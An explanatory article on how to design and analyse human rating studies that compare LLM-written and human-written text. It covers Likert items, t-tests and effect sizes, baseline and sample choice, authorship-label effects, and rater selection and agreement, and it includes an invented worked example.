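# Comparing LLM-Generated Text with Human-Written Text by Human Ratings: Raters, Likert Scales and Statistical Tests

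## What does a rating study comparing model text with human text consist of?

In a rating study, people read texts and score them on qualities such as clarity, relevance or informativeness. Researchers often use these studies to compare texts written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with texts that people wrote for the same purpose. They usually report an average score for each group, say 3.4 for the human texts and 3.7 for the model's, and a statistical test of whether a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

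### The parts of a study

A study starts with prompts, which are questions or tasks. For each prompt, the researchers obtain one text from a human writer and one from a model. A text's source is either human or model, and the study compares the two sources. Both sources have to answer the same prompts because some subjects are harder to write about clearly than others. If people explained tax law and the model explained rainbows, a difference in clarity might come from the subjects alone.

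Raters then read the texts. The raters may be experts, students or crowdworkers (people hired through an online platform). The researchers choose the qualities that raters will score separately (the rating dimensions) and write a question with a fixed set of answers for each. After collecting the scores, the researchers run a statistical test.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a public collection of short fiction, with another 100 written by five language models. Readers scored each story on 11 dimensions, including fluency, originality and surprise, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Statistical tests found no clear difference on nine dimensions. The model stories scored higher on the other two, authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration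 (3.54 against 3.17).

Researchers differ in which dimensions they ask raters to score. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. They found that 13 papers used fluency as a criterion and three used clarity, while 25 criteria appeared only once.

### Why ask readers?

Studies pay people to rate text, even though computers can score it at almost no cost, because automatic scores can miss differences in meaning. The best-known scores, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), measure how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation methods, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out that this rewards surface resemblance at the expense of meaning. If the reference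 is "The committee approved the plan", the sentence "The committee rejected the plan" shares four of its five words, while "Members voted in favour of it" shares none. The survey also describes several studies in which such scores had little or no correlation with raters' opinions of the same texts.

Comparing human text with model text adds a difficulty, because the natural reference is the human text. That text would match itself perfectly, so the model could at best tie with it.

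Some automatic scores don't need a reference text. Tutone and colleagues tried seven scores on their stories, and hardly any agreed with the readers' ratings. One of the seven, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking.

A language model can also act as the rater, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Tutone and colleagues used one in addition to human readers. The judge gave every model story a perfect 5 on six dimensions, including creativity, and scored the model stories significantly higher than the human ones on all 11 dimensions. The human readers saw only two modest differences.

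Human ratings also depend on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared LLM judges with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Ehud Reiter, a researcher in text generation, drew on similar evidence from machine translation. Reiter (2021) argued that researchers should use cheap human ratings only if they know that these agree with high-quality human evaluation, the same condition he sets for automatic scores.

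If a study is meant to show that people find a model's explanations clearer, people's ratings are direct evidence, while an automatic score is a substitute that somebody has to check against those ratings. The psychologist John Carroll made a related argument in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), where he held that the evaluation of a translation must ultimately rest on human judgement. If an objective measure such as a word count could do the job, engineers could presumably build it into the translating program, and using it again to evaluate the program's output would be circular.

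### How the practice developed

Carroll's experiment already closely resembles a modern study. He took passages from a Russian book on cybernetics in six English translations, three by people and three by machines, and split them into sentences. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read it well each scored 144 sentences, and no rater saw the same sentence in two translations. Raters scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, then judged how much the original (or, for the students, a careful translation of it) added to what they had understood. Every human translation had a better average than every machine translation, and the differences were significant in Carroll's tests, although a few machine sentences were indistinguishable from human ones. ALPAC (1966), a report by a United States advisory committee on automatic language processing,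 includes the experiment as an appendix.

The closer precedents for today's studies come from natural language generation, the branch of computing concerned with producing text. *Evaluating and comparing three text-production techniques* (Coch, 1996) had an independent jury assess business reply letters without knowing which were written by people and which were produced by two kinds of software. *Developing and Empirically Evaluating Robust Explanation Generators* (Lester and Porter, 1997) evaluated KNIGHT, a program that generated explanations in biology. One panel of experts wrote explanations on the same topics as the program, and a second panel graded all of them from A to F. KNIGHT scored within half a grade of the experts.

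BLEU and ROUGE then offered a cheaper way to evaluate text, and researchers soon compared such automatic scores with human judgements. *Comparing automatic and human evaluation of NLG systems* (Belz and Reiter, 2006) found that one score, NIST, had a correlation above 0.8 with human judgements of several generators, but that every automatic score it examined was biased towards generators that choose wording by its frequency. Automatic scores still became more common. Van der Lee and colleagues found them in 80% of the 2018 papers they surveyed, against 38% in an earlier survey of papers from 2005 to 2014. Extrinsic evaluation, which measures whether a text helps people with a real task, fell from nearly a quarter of studies to 3%. Most of the remaining human evaluation was intrinsic, meaning that people judged the text itself, as they do in a rating study.

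Interest in doing human evaluation properly picked up around 2021, when the European computational linguistics conference hosted the first workshop on the subject. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the LLM judge against human judgements. Where researchers did check, agreement was moderately high for overall quality but weak for fluency and coherence, the kind of separate qualities that rating studies examine.

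### Items, scales and the numbers they yield

Researchers commonly measure clarity with a Likert item, which is a single statement, such as "This text is clear", with a few ordered answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of several such items about the same quality, whose answers researchers sum or average into one score, but many papers call a single item a Likert scale. In the 2018 papers, the five-point format was the most popular, and researchers who stated how many questions they asked about each quality most often asked one.

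Many studies use formats other than Likert ratings. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers on longer generated texts. They found yes-or-no judgements in 26%, a choice between two texts in 22%, and Likert ratings in 22%.

Answers to a single Likert item are ordinal data, which means the categories have an order but no known distance between them. For example, a rater may need to see only a slightly better text to move from a 3 to a 4, but a much better one to move from a 4 to a 5. In interval data, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal amounts. Averaging ratings treats them as interval data, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. This is one reason researchers dispute the use of t-tests on ratings.

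Carroll took unusual care to space the points on his scale equally. Before the experiment, he sorted about 200 sentences into nine piles so that neighbouring piles looked equally far apart in intelligibility to him, and then wrote a description for each point on the scale. He also timed his raters and found that average reading time fell almost in a straight line as average intelligibility rose, which he took as strong support for the equal spacing. Researchers who just put a 1-to-5 scale in an online questionnaire have no comparable evidence that its points are equally spaced.

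### An invented example

The following data set is invented to make the effect of each decision in a study easy to follow. A team writes 30 prompts, each a question that a general reader might ask. A person and a model each answer every prompt, which gives 60 texts. The team recruits 60 raters, and each rates the clarity of 10 texts on one five-point Likert item. This gives 600 ratings, 10 for each text.

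| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 15 | 45 | 90 | 105 | 45 | 300 | 3.40 |
| Model texts | 9 | 30 | 75 | 117 | 69 | 300 | 3.69 |

The mean rating of the model texts is 0.29 points higher than that of the human texts. Raters gave a 4 or a 5 to 62% of the model texts they read and to half of the human texts.

### Testing the difference

Even if model and human texts were equally clear on average, their mean clarity ratings would almost never be identical, because raters differ in mood and strictness and texts differ in quality. Researchers therefore start from the null hypothesis that ratings for the two sources have the same underlying mean, and calculate how poorly the data fit it.

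The commonest tool is the two-sample t statistic, which is the difference in means divided by its standard error:

t = (mean of model ratings − mean of human ratings) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is a measure of how far the difference would typically stray from its true value if the team repeated the study with fresh ratings. It depends on the variance of each group (roughly, the average squared distance of a rating from its group's mean) and on the number of ratings:

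standard error = √(variance of human ratings / 300 + variance of model ratings / 300)

In the example, the variances are 1.144 for the human texts and 1.057 for the model texts, so the standard error is √(2.201 / 300), or about 0.086. The observed difference of 0.29 is about 3.4 times the standard error, which gives a t of about 3.4.

The researchers then calculate a p-value from t. This is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions were true. Here it is about 0.0008. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 and call the difference statistically significant.

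Statistical tests can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty studies of sources that do not differ, provided that the test's assumptions hold. A missed effect is a real difference that the test fails to detect. For example, Tutone and colleagues report originality ratings of 3.13 for human stories and 3.18 for model stories, with a p-value of 0.845. Readers may find the stories equally original, or the difference may be too small for a study of that size to detect.

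Effect size measures how large a difference is, which is separate from whether the difference is statistically significant. A common version, Cohen's d, divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For the invented ratings, d is 0.29 / 1.05, or about 0.28, which lies between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) by Cohen's rule of thumb. With 30 ratings per source instead of 300, and the same means and spread, d would still be 0.28, but t would drop to about 1.1 and the p-value would rise to about 0.3. Because the p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, a reader needs the effect size as well.

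In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific passages with LLM paraphrases of them, on a scale where zero was neutral and negative numbers meant a preference for the paraphrase. Clarity averaged −0.44, with a test statistic of −7.53, a p-value that rounded to 0.000 and an effect size of −0.38. Raters still preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts.

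Many papers give no such figures. Mei and colleagues found statistical reporting in only 9% of the papers they read.

The invented team's t of 3.4 is a naive first estimate, although many researchers would stop there and conclude that the model writes more clearly. The formula treats the 600 ratings as independent, but ratings that share a rater, a text or a prompt tend to resemble one another. It also assumes that the five answer options are evenly spaced. The later steps of the analysis test whether the team can trust the figure.

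## Which texts should be compared, and should raters know who wrote them?

The gap of 0.29 points in the invented study comes from 30 answers by particular people and 30 by a particular model. Other writers, or a different prompt for the model, could have shrunk or reversed it. A label telling raters who wrote each text could have done the same. A statistical test can't detect these effects, because it uses only the ratings that these texts received.

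### Who wrote the human texts?

Tutone and colleagues took their human stories from WritingPrompts, an online forum where members post short fiction. Beguš instead used stories by crowdworkers, according to The Independent. In 2019 the crowdworkers wrote about a person who creates an artificial human that somebody then falls in love with, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 later answered the same prompts.

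The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence chose a much stronger baseline, four published authors including himself. Visitors to his blog rated eight stories of about 350 words without knowing which ones came from AI. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 people voted, and on average they rated the AI stories higher. The four authors have sold about 15 million books between them (Lawrence, 2025), but they made their names with long novels. Lawrence is sure that the human writers would win at 20,000 words, but he did not test this because he could not expect enough people to read eight novellas. A model's win over crowdworkers does not show that it would beat professionals, and a win over professionals at 350 words may not hold for longer texts.

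The human writers may also have had a different task from the model. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia introductions as the human texts and asked three models to rephrase them for readability. Raters chose the more readable version. The models started from a finished draft and were told what to improve, while the Wikipedia editors had written an encyclopedia entry without that instruction.

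The age of the human texts also matters, because texts written after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 may contain some AI writing. Chein and his team at Temple University therefore chose human samples from before generative AI became widely available, and also checked each one with AI detection tools. However, older texts may have been in a model's training data, and the model may borrow from them.

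The right baseline depends on the decision the study should inform. Suppose the invented team works for a general-interest website where freelancers answer readers' questions, and wants to know whether a model could do that job. It should then hire such freelancers to write the 30 human answers, and give them the same instructions as the model. If raters found the model's answers clearer than theirs, that would not show that the model writes more clearly than people in general.

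### Which outputs should represent the model?

A model's results depend heavily on what researchers ask it to do. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, participants rated how much they empathised with stories by people and by ChatGPT. When the researchers retrieved ChatGPT's stories from a collection, the human stories scored higher (4.01 against 3.83, Cohen's d = 0.24). When ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to the participant's own, ChatGPT's stories scored higher (4.30 against 3.96, d = 0.47). The human stories came from a collection both times, so in the second comparison only ChatGPT could fit its story to the reader. The second comparison is a fair test of a chatbot that will respond to each user, but poor evidence that ChatGPT writes more moving stories than people do.

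Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers have to decide which one the raters see. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested the effect of this choice with poems. Participants could tell the model's poems from human poems when the researchers picked the model's poems at random, but not when a person picked the best ones.

A rough calculation shows how much hand-picking could add to a rating. Suppose that the model's answers to one question vary in clarity from one attempt to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of five attempts lies on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

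expected gain = 1.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.46 points

That is more than the 0.29-point gap in the invented study. The figure holds only if the person who picks has the same taste as the raters, so the real gain would be smaller.

Many people generate several drafts with a model and keep the best, and a study of that practice should hand-pick texts in the same way. Such a study measures a person working with a model, so the human writers should also be able to choose among several drafts. Chein's team decided against refining ChatGPT's outputs, noting earlier findings that such outputs feel much more human once people select them.

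Researchers should also report the exact model, its settings and the date they generated the text. Zhu and colleagues name the versions of the three models they used and collected every response between 10 and 17 August 2024. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the study's results apply to the models available at that time.

### Length and formatting

Raters can easily see that one text is much longer than another, or that it has headings and bullet points. If the LLM-generated and human-written texts differ in these ways, a gap in their clarity ratings may reflect length or layout more than wording.

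Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, compared human and LLM articles of very different lengths. They collected 1,498 false claims about COVID-19 from February to July 2020, each with an article by a professional fact-checking organisation, and had GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B write fact-checking articles on the same claims. The human articles averaged 765 words. The prompt asked the models for about 800 words, but their articles averaged 335.

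To deal with this, the researchers limited the human articles that raters would see to those of 250 to 400 words, a range they chose to suit the models' typical length, and paired each with a model's article on the same claim. This left 167 pairs, about 11% of the original set. The human articles in these pairs averaged 351 words and the models' articles 334.

The researchers then recruited 99 raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each rater compared five random pairs, in shuffled order, and said on a seven-point scale which article was clearer, which gave the information needed to understand the fact, and which was more persuasive. The raters knew only that the study was about different ways of writing fact-checks. About 62% of the 495 responses favoured the model's article on each question. On information and persuasiveness, around 30% favoured the human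 article and the rest showed no preference.

Because the lengths were so close, length is unlikely to explain this result. However, the restriction also limits the human writing that the study covers. A typical article in the collection was more than twice as long as the ones that raters saw. Fact-checkers may write briefly when a claim is easy to refute or when they have little time, and their short articles may be better or worse than their long ones. The result therefore applies to short professional fact-checks, and it is unknown how raters would have judged the 765-word articles against the models' articles.

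The restriction also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions. Using automatic measures of language, Zhou and colleagues found that the models' articles used less evidence and were harder to read. They contrast this with the raters' preference and suggest that readers may value a professional appearance over depth. But the automatic measures covered all 1,498 claims, while the raters saw only the 167 short pairs, so part of the contrast may come from comparing different sets of human articles.

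Matching length left other differences. Raters said they liked the models' articles because these started with the main point, stayed on topic and kept a calm tone, and some described human articles as scattered or angry. Organisation and tone are part of writing quality, so most researchers would want them to count. Whether visual layout should count is less clear. Headings and bullet points belong in the comparison if readers will see them in the model's answers. If the study is about wording, researchers can ask both sources for plain paragraphs. Removing the formatting afterwards is riskier, because a list without its bullets may read badly.

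Asking for a given length may only partly work, as the 800-word request showed. Zhu and colleagues asked their models to match the length of the human texts. The models came fairly close, averaging 66 words against 71 for rephrased paragraphs and 231 against 256 for persuasive texts, but their news summaries were longer than the human ones, at 44 words against 36. Raters chose the summary that presented "the most relevant information in a clear manner", and they favoured the models most on this task. Length may have helped, since eight extra words leave room for another fact.

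The hypothetical team asks both the human writers and the model for 150 to 200 words in plain paragraphs and rejects answers outside that range. It keeps the model's first qualifying answer without judging its quality.

### What a label does to the same text

Even with well-chosen texts, raters may score a text differently once they know who wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) studied this in 16 preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the experiments had 27,491 participants in total.

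In one study, 1,342 American adults each read one of six poems by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that ChatGPT had written the poem and told the others that a poet had. Participants then rated the poem's quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it, each from 1 to 7. Because both groups read the same poems, any systematic difference in their ratings must come from the label. Participants who were told that ChatGPT had written the poem gave lower ratings on all three.

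The other experiments used prose as well as poetry, first-person and third-person stories, and characters who were people, animals or aliens. The researchers also tried telling participants what the AI could do, and describing a person and an AI as working together. The penalty varied, but they found nothing that reliably removed it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In an experiment with 2,755 participants, the label's baseline effect was significant for enjoyment (p = 0.029) but not for creativity (p = 0.412) or quality (p = 0.909). In another, with 2,739 participants, the penalty for creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens.

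The researchers also examined why the AI label lowered ratings. In an experiment with narrative prose, participants who saw the label thought the text was less authentic and less human, and believed less effort had gone into it. Once the researchers adjusted for any one of these impressions, the label no longer significantly lowered the ratings. This fits the idea that readers value the human work behind a story. But it is weak evidence of cause, because participants reported these impressions after seeing the label, and a low opinion of the text could have affected all their answers.

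Labels do not affect every kind of response. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. Most believed the label, and the messages moved their opinions by almost 10 points, but the label did not affect the size of the change. That experiment measured changes of opinion about a policy, whereas Raj, Berg and Seamans asked for judgements of creative writing, and people may care more about who wrote a poem than who wrote an argument.

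### Separating the true source from the stated one

If raters see correct labels, researchers cannot tell how much of a difference in ratings comes from the writing and how much from the label. They can separate the two effects by labeling each text at random as human-written or model-written, whatever its true source. This gives four combinations of true and stated source.

Suppose that the invented team runs a follow-up of this kind and gets these mean clarity ratings:

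| True source | Raters told "human" | Raters told "model" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 3.55 | 3.25 | 3.40 |
| Model texts | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.69 |

The effect of the true source is the difference between the row averages, 3.69 − 3.40 = 0.29. The effect of the stated source is the difference between the averages of the two label columns, about 3.70 − 3.40 = 0.30 in favour of the human label. A team that used only correct labels would have compared 3.55 with 3.54 and concluded that the sources were equally clear, because the effect of the label would have cancelled out the effect of the true source.

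In this table, the label lowers the ratings of both sources by 0.30 points. If it lowered the ratings of the model texts more than those of the human texts, the two factors would interact, and researchers would have to report the label's effect separately for each source.

Zhu and colleagues ran a version of this design with pairs of texts. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between a human text and a model's text. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels, with the model's text marked "Human Generated" and the human text marked "AI Generated". The researchers collected 16,200 judgements across three writing tasks. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the human text, whatever its label. The last column is the average of the correct and swapped conditions, calculated from their figures.

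| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Average of correct and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 | 48.2 |
| Summarising | 45.0 | 60.8 | 23.5 | 42.2 |
| Persuading | 48.9 | 63.7 | 31.6 | 47.7 |

With no labels, raters slightly favoured the models in all three tasks. With correct labels, they favoured the human texts by nearly two to one in rephrasing, and swapped labels reversed that preference. The last column stays within three percentage points of the first, as one would expect if correct and swapped labels shifted preferences by about the same amount in opposite directions. The abstract's figure of a preference over 30% stronger is a relative change. For rephrasing, support for the human text rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with correct labels, a rise of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the starting value.

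Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, varied both the actual and the stated author of short stories. Each of their 1,682 adult participants read one of six stories. People had written three of these, and ChatGPT had written the other three on comparable themes (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The researchers generated the AI stories from the human ones (新京报, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). They told half of the participants that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had (abstract of the preprint, *Bot or not*), so each story was labelled correctly for some readers and incorrectly for others.

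Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, as Il Foglio reports in *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave ratings about 3% higher when they believed that a person was the author. AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The invented table shows the same pattern. With only three stories from each source, the result may reflect those particular stories more than a general difference between human and AI fiction.

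In this experiment the true source mattered more than the label, but in Zhu and colleagues' study the label mattered far more. Differences in design may explain much of this. Here, each reader saw one story with one label and had nothing to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues' crowdworkers saw "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" side by side and had to choose. When two texts seemed about equally good, the label could decide the choice, so a slight preference could become a large majority.

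The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with ChatGPT stories that also separated the true author from the stated one. As at Villanova, stories labeled as AI-written got lower ratings whoever had written them. Unlike at Villanova, ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as the human ones but not better. The two studies used different stories and models, and the label effect may be more stable across such changes than any ranking of human and model writing.

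Even when the sources are crossed, a gap between the two labels could mean that readers mark AI writing down or that they mark human writing up. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue for the second explanation in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, which compared AI with human experts on persuasive content. Testing it requires a third group of raters who see no label. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* includes such a comparison. For the stories from the two collections, telling raters who wrote them lowered ChatGPT's average from 3.83 to 3.61 but raised the human average only from 4.01 to 4.10. For the stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to participants, it lowered ChatGPT's average from 4.30 to 4.02 and left the human average almost unchanged. Most of the change in that study therefore came from raters marking ChatGPT down.

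### When raters guess the source

Most comparisons of human and model text are blind, meaning that researchers do not tell raters who wrote each text. Raters can still form their own opinion about the author.

Raters often guess authorship badly. After the labelling experiment, Sears and Weisberg ran two more, in which 905 other adults read both human and AI stories and guessed who wrote each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, no better than chance. People who said they knew AI well did better, but people who said they knew literature did not. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell news articles by six models from human ones.

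Readers did much better in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, correctly identifying 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 AI answers, an accuracy of 83%. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), where participants judged justifications for moral and other choices, accuracy was above chance but below 75%. According to the review of earlier work in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence*, accuracy varies with the model's sophistication and the text's length, and people can be very confident while guessing no better than chance.

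How much this matters depends on how accurate the guesses are. Suppose that believing a text to be the model's lowers its rating by 0.30 points, as the label did in the invented follow-up. If raters recognised the sources as well as the readers of the retina answers did, they would suspect 70% of the model texts and about 4% of the human texts:

bias against the model = 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.04) ≈ 0.20 points

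A true gap of 0.29 would then show up as about 0.09, even though nobody had told the raters who wrote the texts. If raters guessed at random, they would suspect both sources equally often, so the penalties would add noise to the ratings but cancel out in the comparison.

Researchers can check whether ratings are related to raters' beliefs about authorship by asking raters to guess who wrote each text. This question should come after the last rating, since it reveals that AI is involved. In the test without labels by Zhu and colleagues, crowdworkers guessed which text was human before choosing the one they preferred. A statistical test showed that guesses and preferences were related, but the order of the questions may have contributed to this.

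Comparing the ratings of raters who suspected a model with the ratings of those who did not is hard to interpret, because a rater may mark a text down after deciding that a model wrote it, or may decide that a model wrote it because it is dull. Researchers can isolate the effect of the belief only by assigning authorship labels at random. They should still report raters' guesses with the ratings, because the guesses help to check whether a blind study was blind in practice.

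### When should a study disclose the source?

If the study measures the quality of the writing, raters should not know who wrote each text. If it measures how people will respond to a product, raters should see whatever users will see. A support service that plans to tell users they are reading a chatbot's words would learn little from blind ratings. In the empathy study, ChatGPT's tailored stories had a clear advantage when readers did not know who wrote them, but no significant advantage when they did.

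To study how authorship labels affect ratings, researchers have to vary the labels, and pairing each label with both human and AI texts means giving some raters false information. Zhu and colleagues defend the deception as brief, minimal in risk and necessary, because raters who knew the real origins could not have shown how labels change their judgement. Their university's review board classed the study as exempt. Researchers who do not want to deceive anyone can compare correct labels with no labels, as the empathy study did. This measures how much disclosure changes the result, but not how raters judge a human text labelled as AI-written or an AI text labelled as human-written.

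Withholding the source is milder than lying about it, but raters may still feel misled when they find out. Zhou and colleagues told their participants at the end that LLMs had written half of the articles. The invented team also explains who wrote the texts at the end, after collecting all 600 clarity ratings without labels and then asking each rater to guess the source of the 10 texts.

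## Who should do the rating, and how are raters recruited and screened?

The invented team now has 60 answers of similar length and a plan to hide who wrote them. It could hire crowdworkers to rate them, ask experts such as editors or teachers, or recruit readers of the website where the answers would appear. These groups notice different things in a text and differ in cost.

### What each group can judge

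Two experiments from 2021 gave good reason to doubt crowdworkers' ratings, though the models they used are now long out of date. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, with three English teachers. The study used 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with a human story and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three people scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance to the prompt.

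| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one source at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both sources side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three batches of workers who rated the same human stories on different days. The gap in relevance between human and GPT-2 stories ranged from 0.02 to 0.27 points across the batches. The teachers, by contrast, rated the human stories well above the GPT-2 stories.

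The teachers' expertise is probably only part of the reason. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, whereas different workers rated each set, so one group of workers may have used the scale more generously than another. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, they too preferred the human one, though by less than the teachers did. The teachers also read all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so if they became stricter in between, this would have looked like a difference between the sources.

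Expert raters were fairly inexpensive. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from the workers and $187.50 from the teachers, who were recruited through personal contacts. Three certified teachers hired on the freelance site Upwork cost $262.50 and reached the same conclusions.

In the other 2021 experiment, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a person or a model had written short stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50%, no better than chance, with GPT-3. The researchers then sorted 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group and found nearly twice as many comments on form, such as spelling and style, as on meaning. Giving workers three practice texts with the answers explained raised accuracy only to 55%. These workers were guessing the source, not rating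 quality, but raters who focus mainly on form will also give high marks to a fluent answer that is wrong. This matters more with current models, which seldom make grammatical mistakes.

Crowdworkers are better suited to rating some dimensions than others. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2020 study of summaries which found that crowdworkers could judge most qualities, if researchers interpreted the results carefully, but that experts were needed to judge redundancy and usefulness.

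Experts already know the subject or read for a living, so they may not notice what would confuse a beginner. Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CWF*, instead asked the intended readers. Children, teenagers and adults rated popular science articles that six AI systems had adapted to their age group, answering questions about mental effort, interest and trust. The study included no human-written articles, but two of the systems differed only in that one had an extra fact-checking stage. This stage raised scores on an automatic measure of accuracy by 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for every age group, yet the readers rated the fact-checked articles slightly lower (3.48 against 3.54 among children, 3.94 against 3.99 among adults). They could report how well an article suited them, but their ratings did not reflect the gain in accuracy.

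The hypothetical team wants to know whether the website's readers find the answers clear, so it needs raters who resemble those readers. If it also wanted to know whether the answers were correct, it would need raters who know the subject of each answer.

### How closely raters agree

Researchers usually report how far raters agree, and all three of the studies above use Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

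Observed disagreement is how far apart the ratings of the same text are. Expected disagreement is how far apart they would be if all the ratings were shuffled among the texts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that two ratings of the same text are no closer than two ratings picked at random, and a negative alpha means that they are further apart. The ordinal version treats a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Cohen's kappa, another common coefficient, also corrects for chance but compares only two raters at a time.

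Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when most answers are the same. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people label whether passages from interviews with diplomats concerned commercial issues. Pairs of labelers agreed 90% of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.37. Most labels were "no", so two labels picked at random would have differed only about 15.9% of the time, which makes alpha 1 − 0.100 / 0.159, or about 0.37.

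For the same reason, a low alpha does not always mean careless raters. Karpinska's three teachers agreed exactly on the grammar score for 24.5% of the GPT-2 stories and on the relevance score for 25.5%, yet alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The stories differed little in grammar, which was nearly always good, but varied widely in relevance. If the invented team's 60 answers are all fairly clear, its alpha could be low even with attentive raters.

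Averaging many ratings can also make up for weak agreement between individuals. If the reliability of one rater is r, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and 10 raters for each text, the reliability of the average rating is 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77. Papers therefore need to state whether they report agreement between raters or the reliability of the average. Fu and colleagues report both, with an alpha of 0.78 to 0.80 for agreement between participants and an intraclass correlation of about 0.97 for the reliability of a group's average.

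Most of the newer evidence on crowdworkers comes from text annotation, in which people sort texts into categories by written rules rather than rate their quality. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 LLMs, 165 crowdworkers and three human coders the same written rules for classification tasks from 14 political science papers. The LLMs, apart from the oldest, agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, alpha was 0.61 among the coders and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between LLMs and coders. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the LLMs did, in both the easier and the harder tasks.

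The coders were the researchers, all PhD students in political science. They had no training on the tasks, but they had read the original articles and checked the rules against them, which the crowdworkers had not. The crowdworkers' lower agreement may therefore reflect less knowledge as well as less care. The result is also hard to apply to clarity ratings, because a crowdworker who finds a text less clear than a PhD student does may be accurately reporting how it reads to him, whereas one who breaks a written rule has made a mistake.

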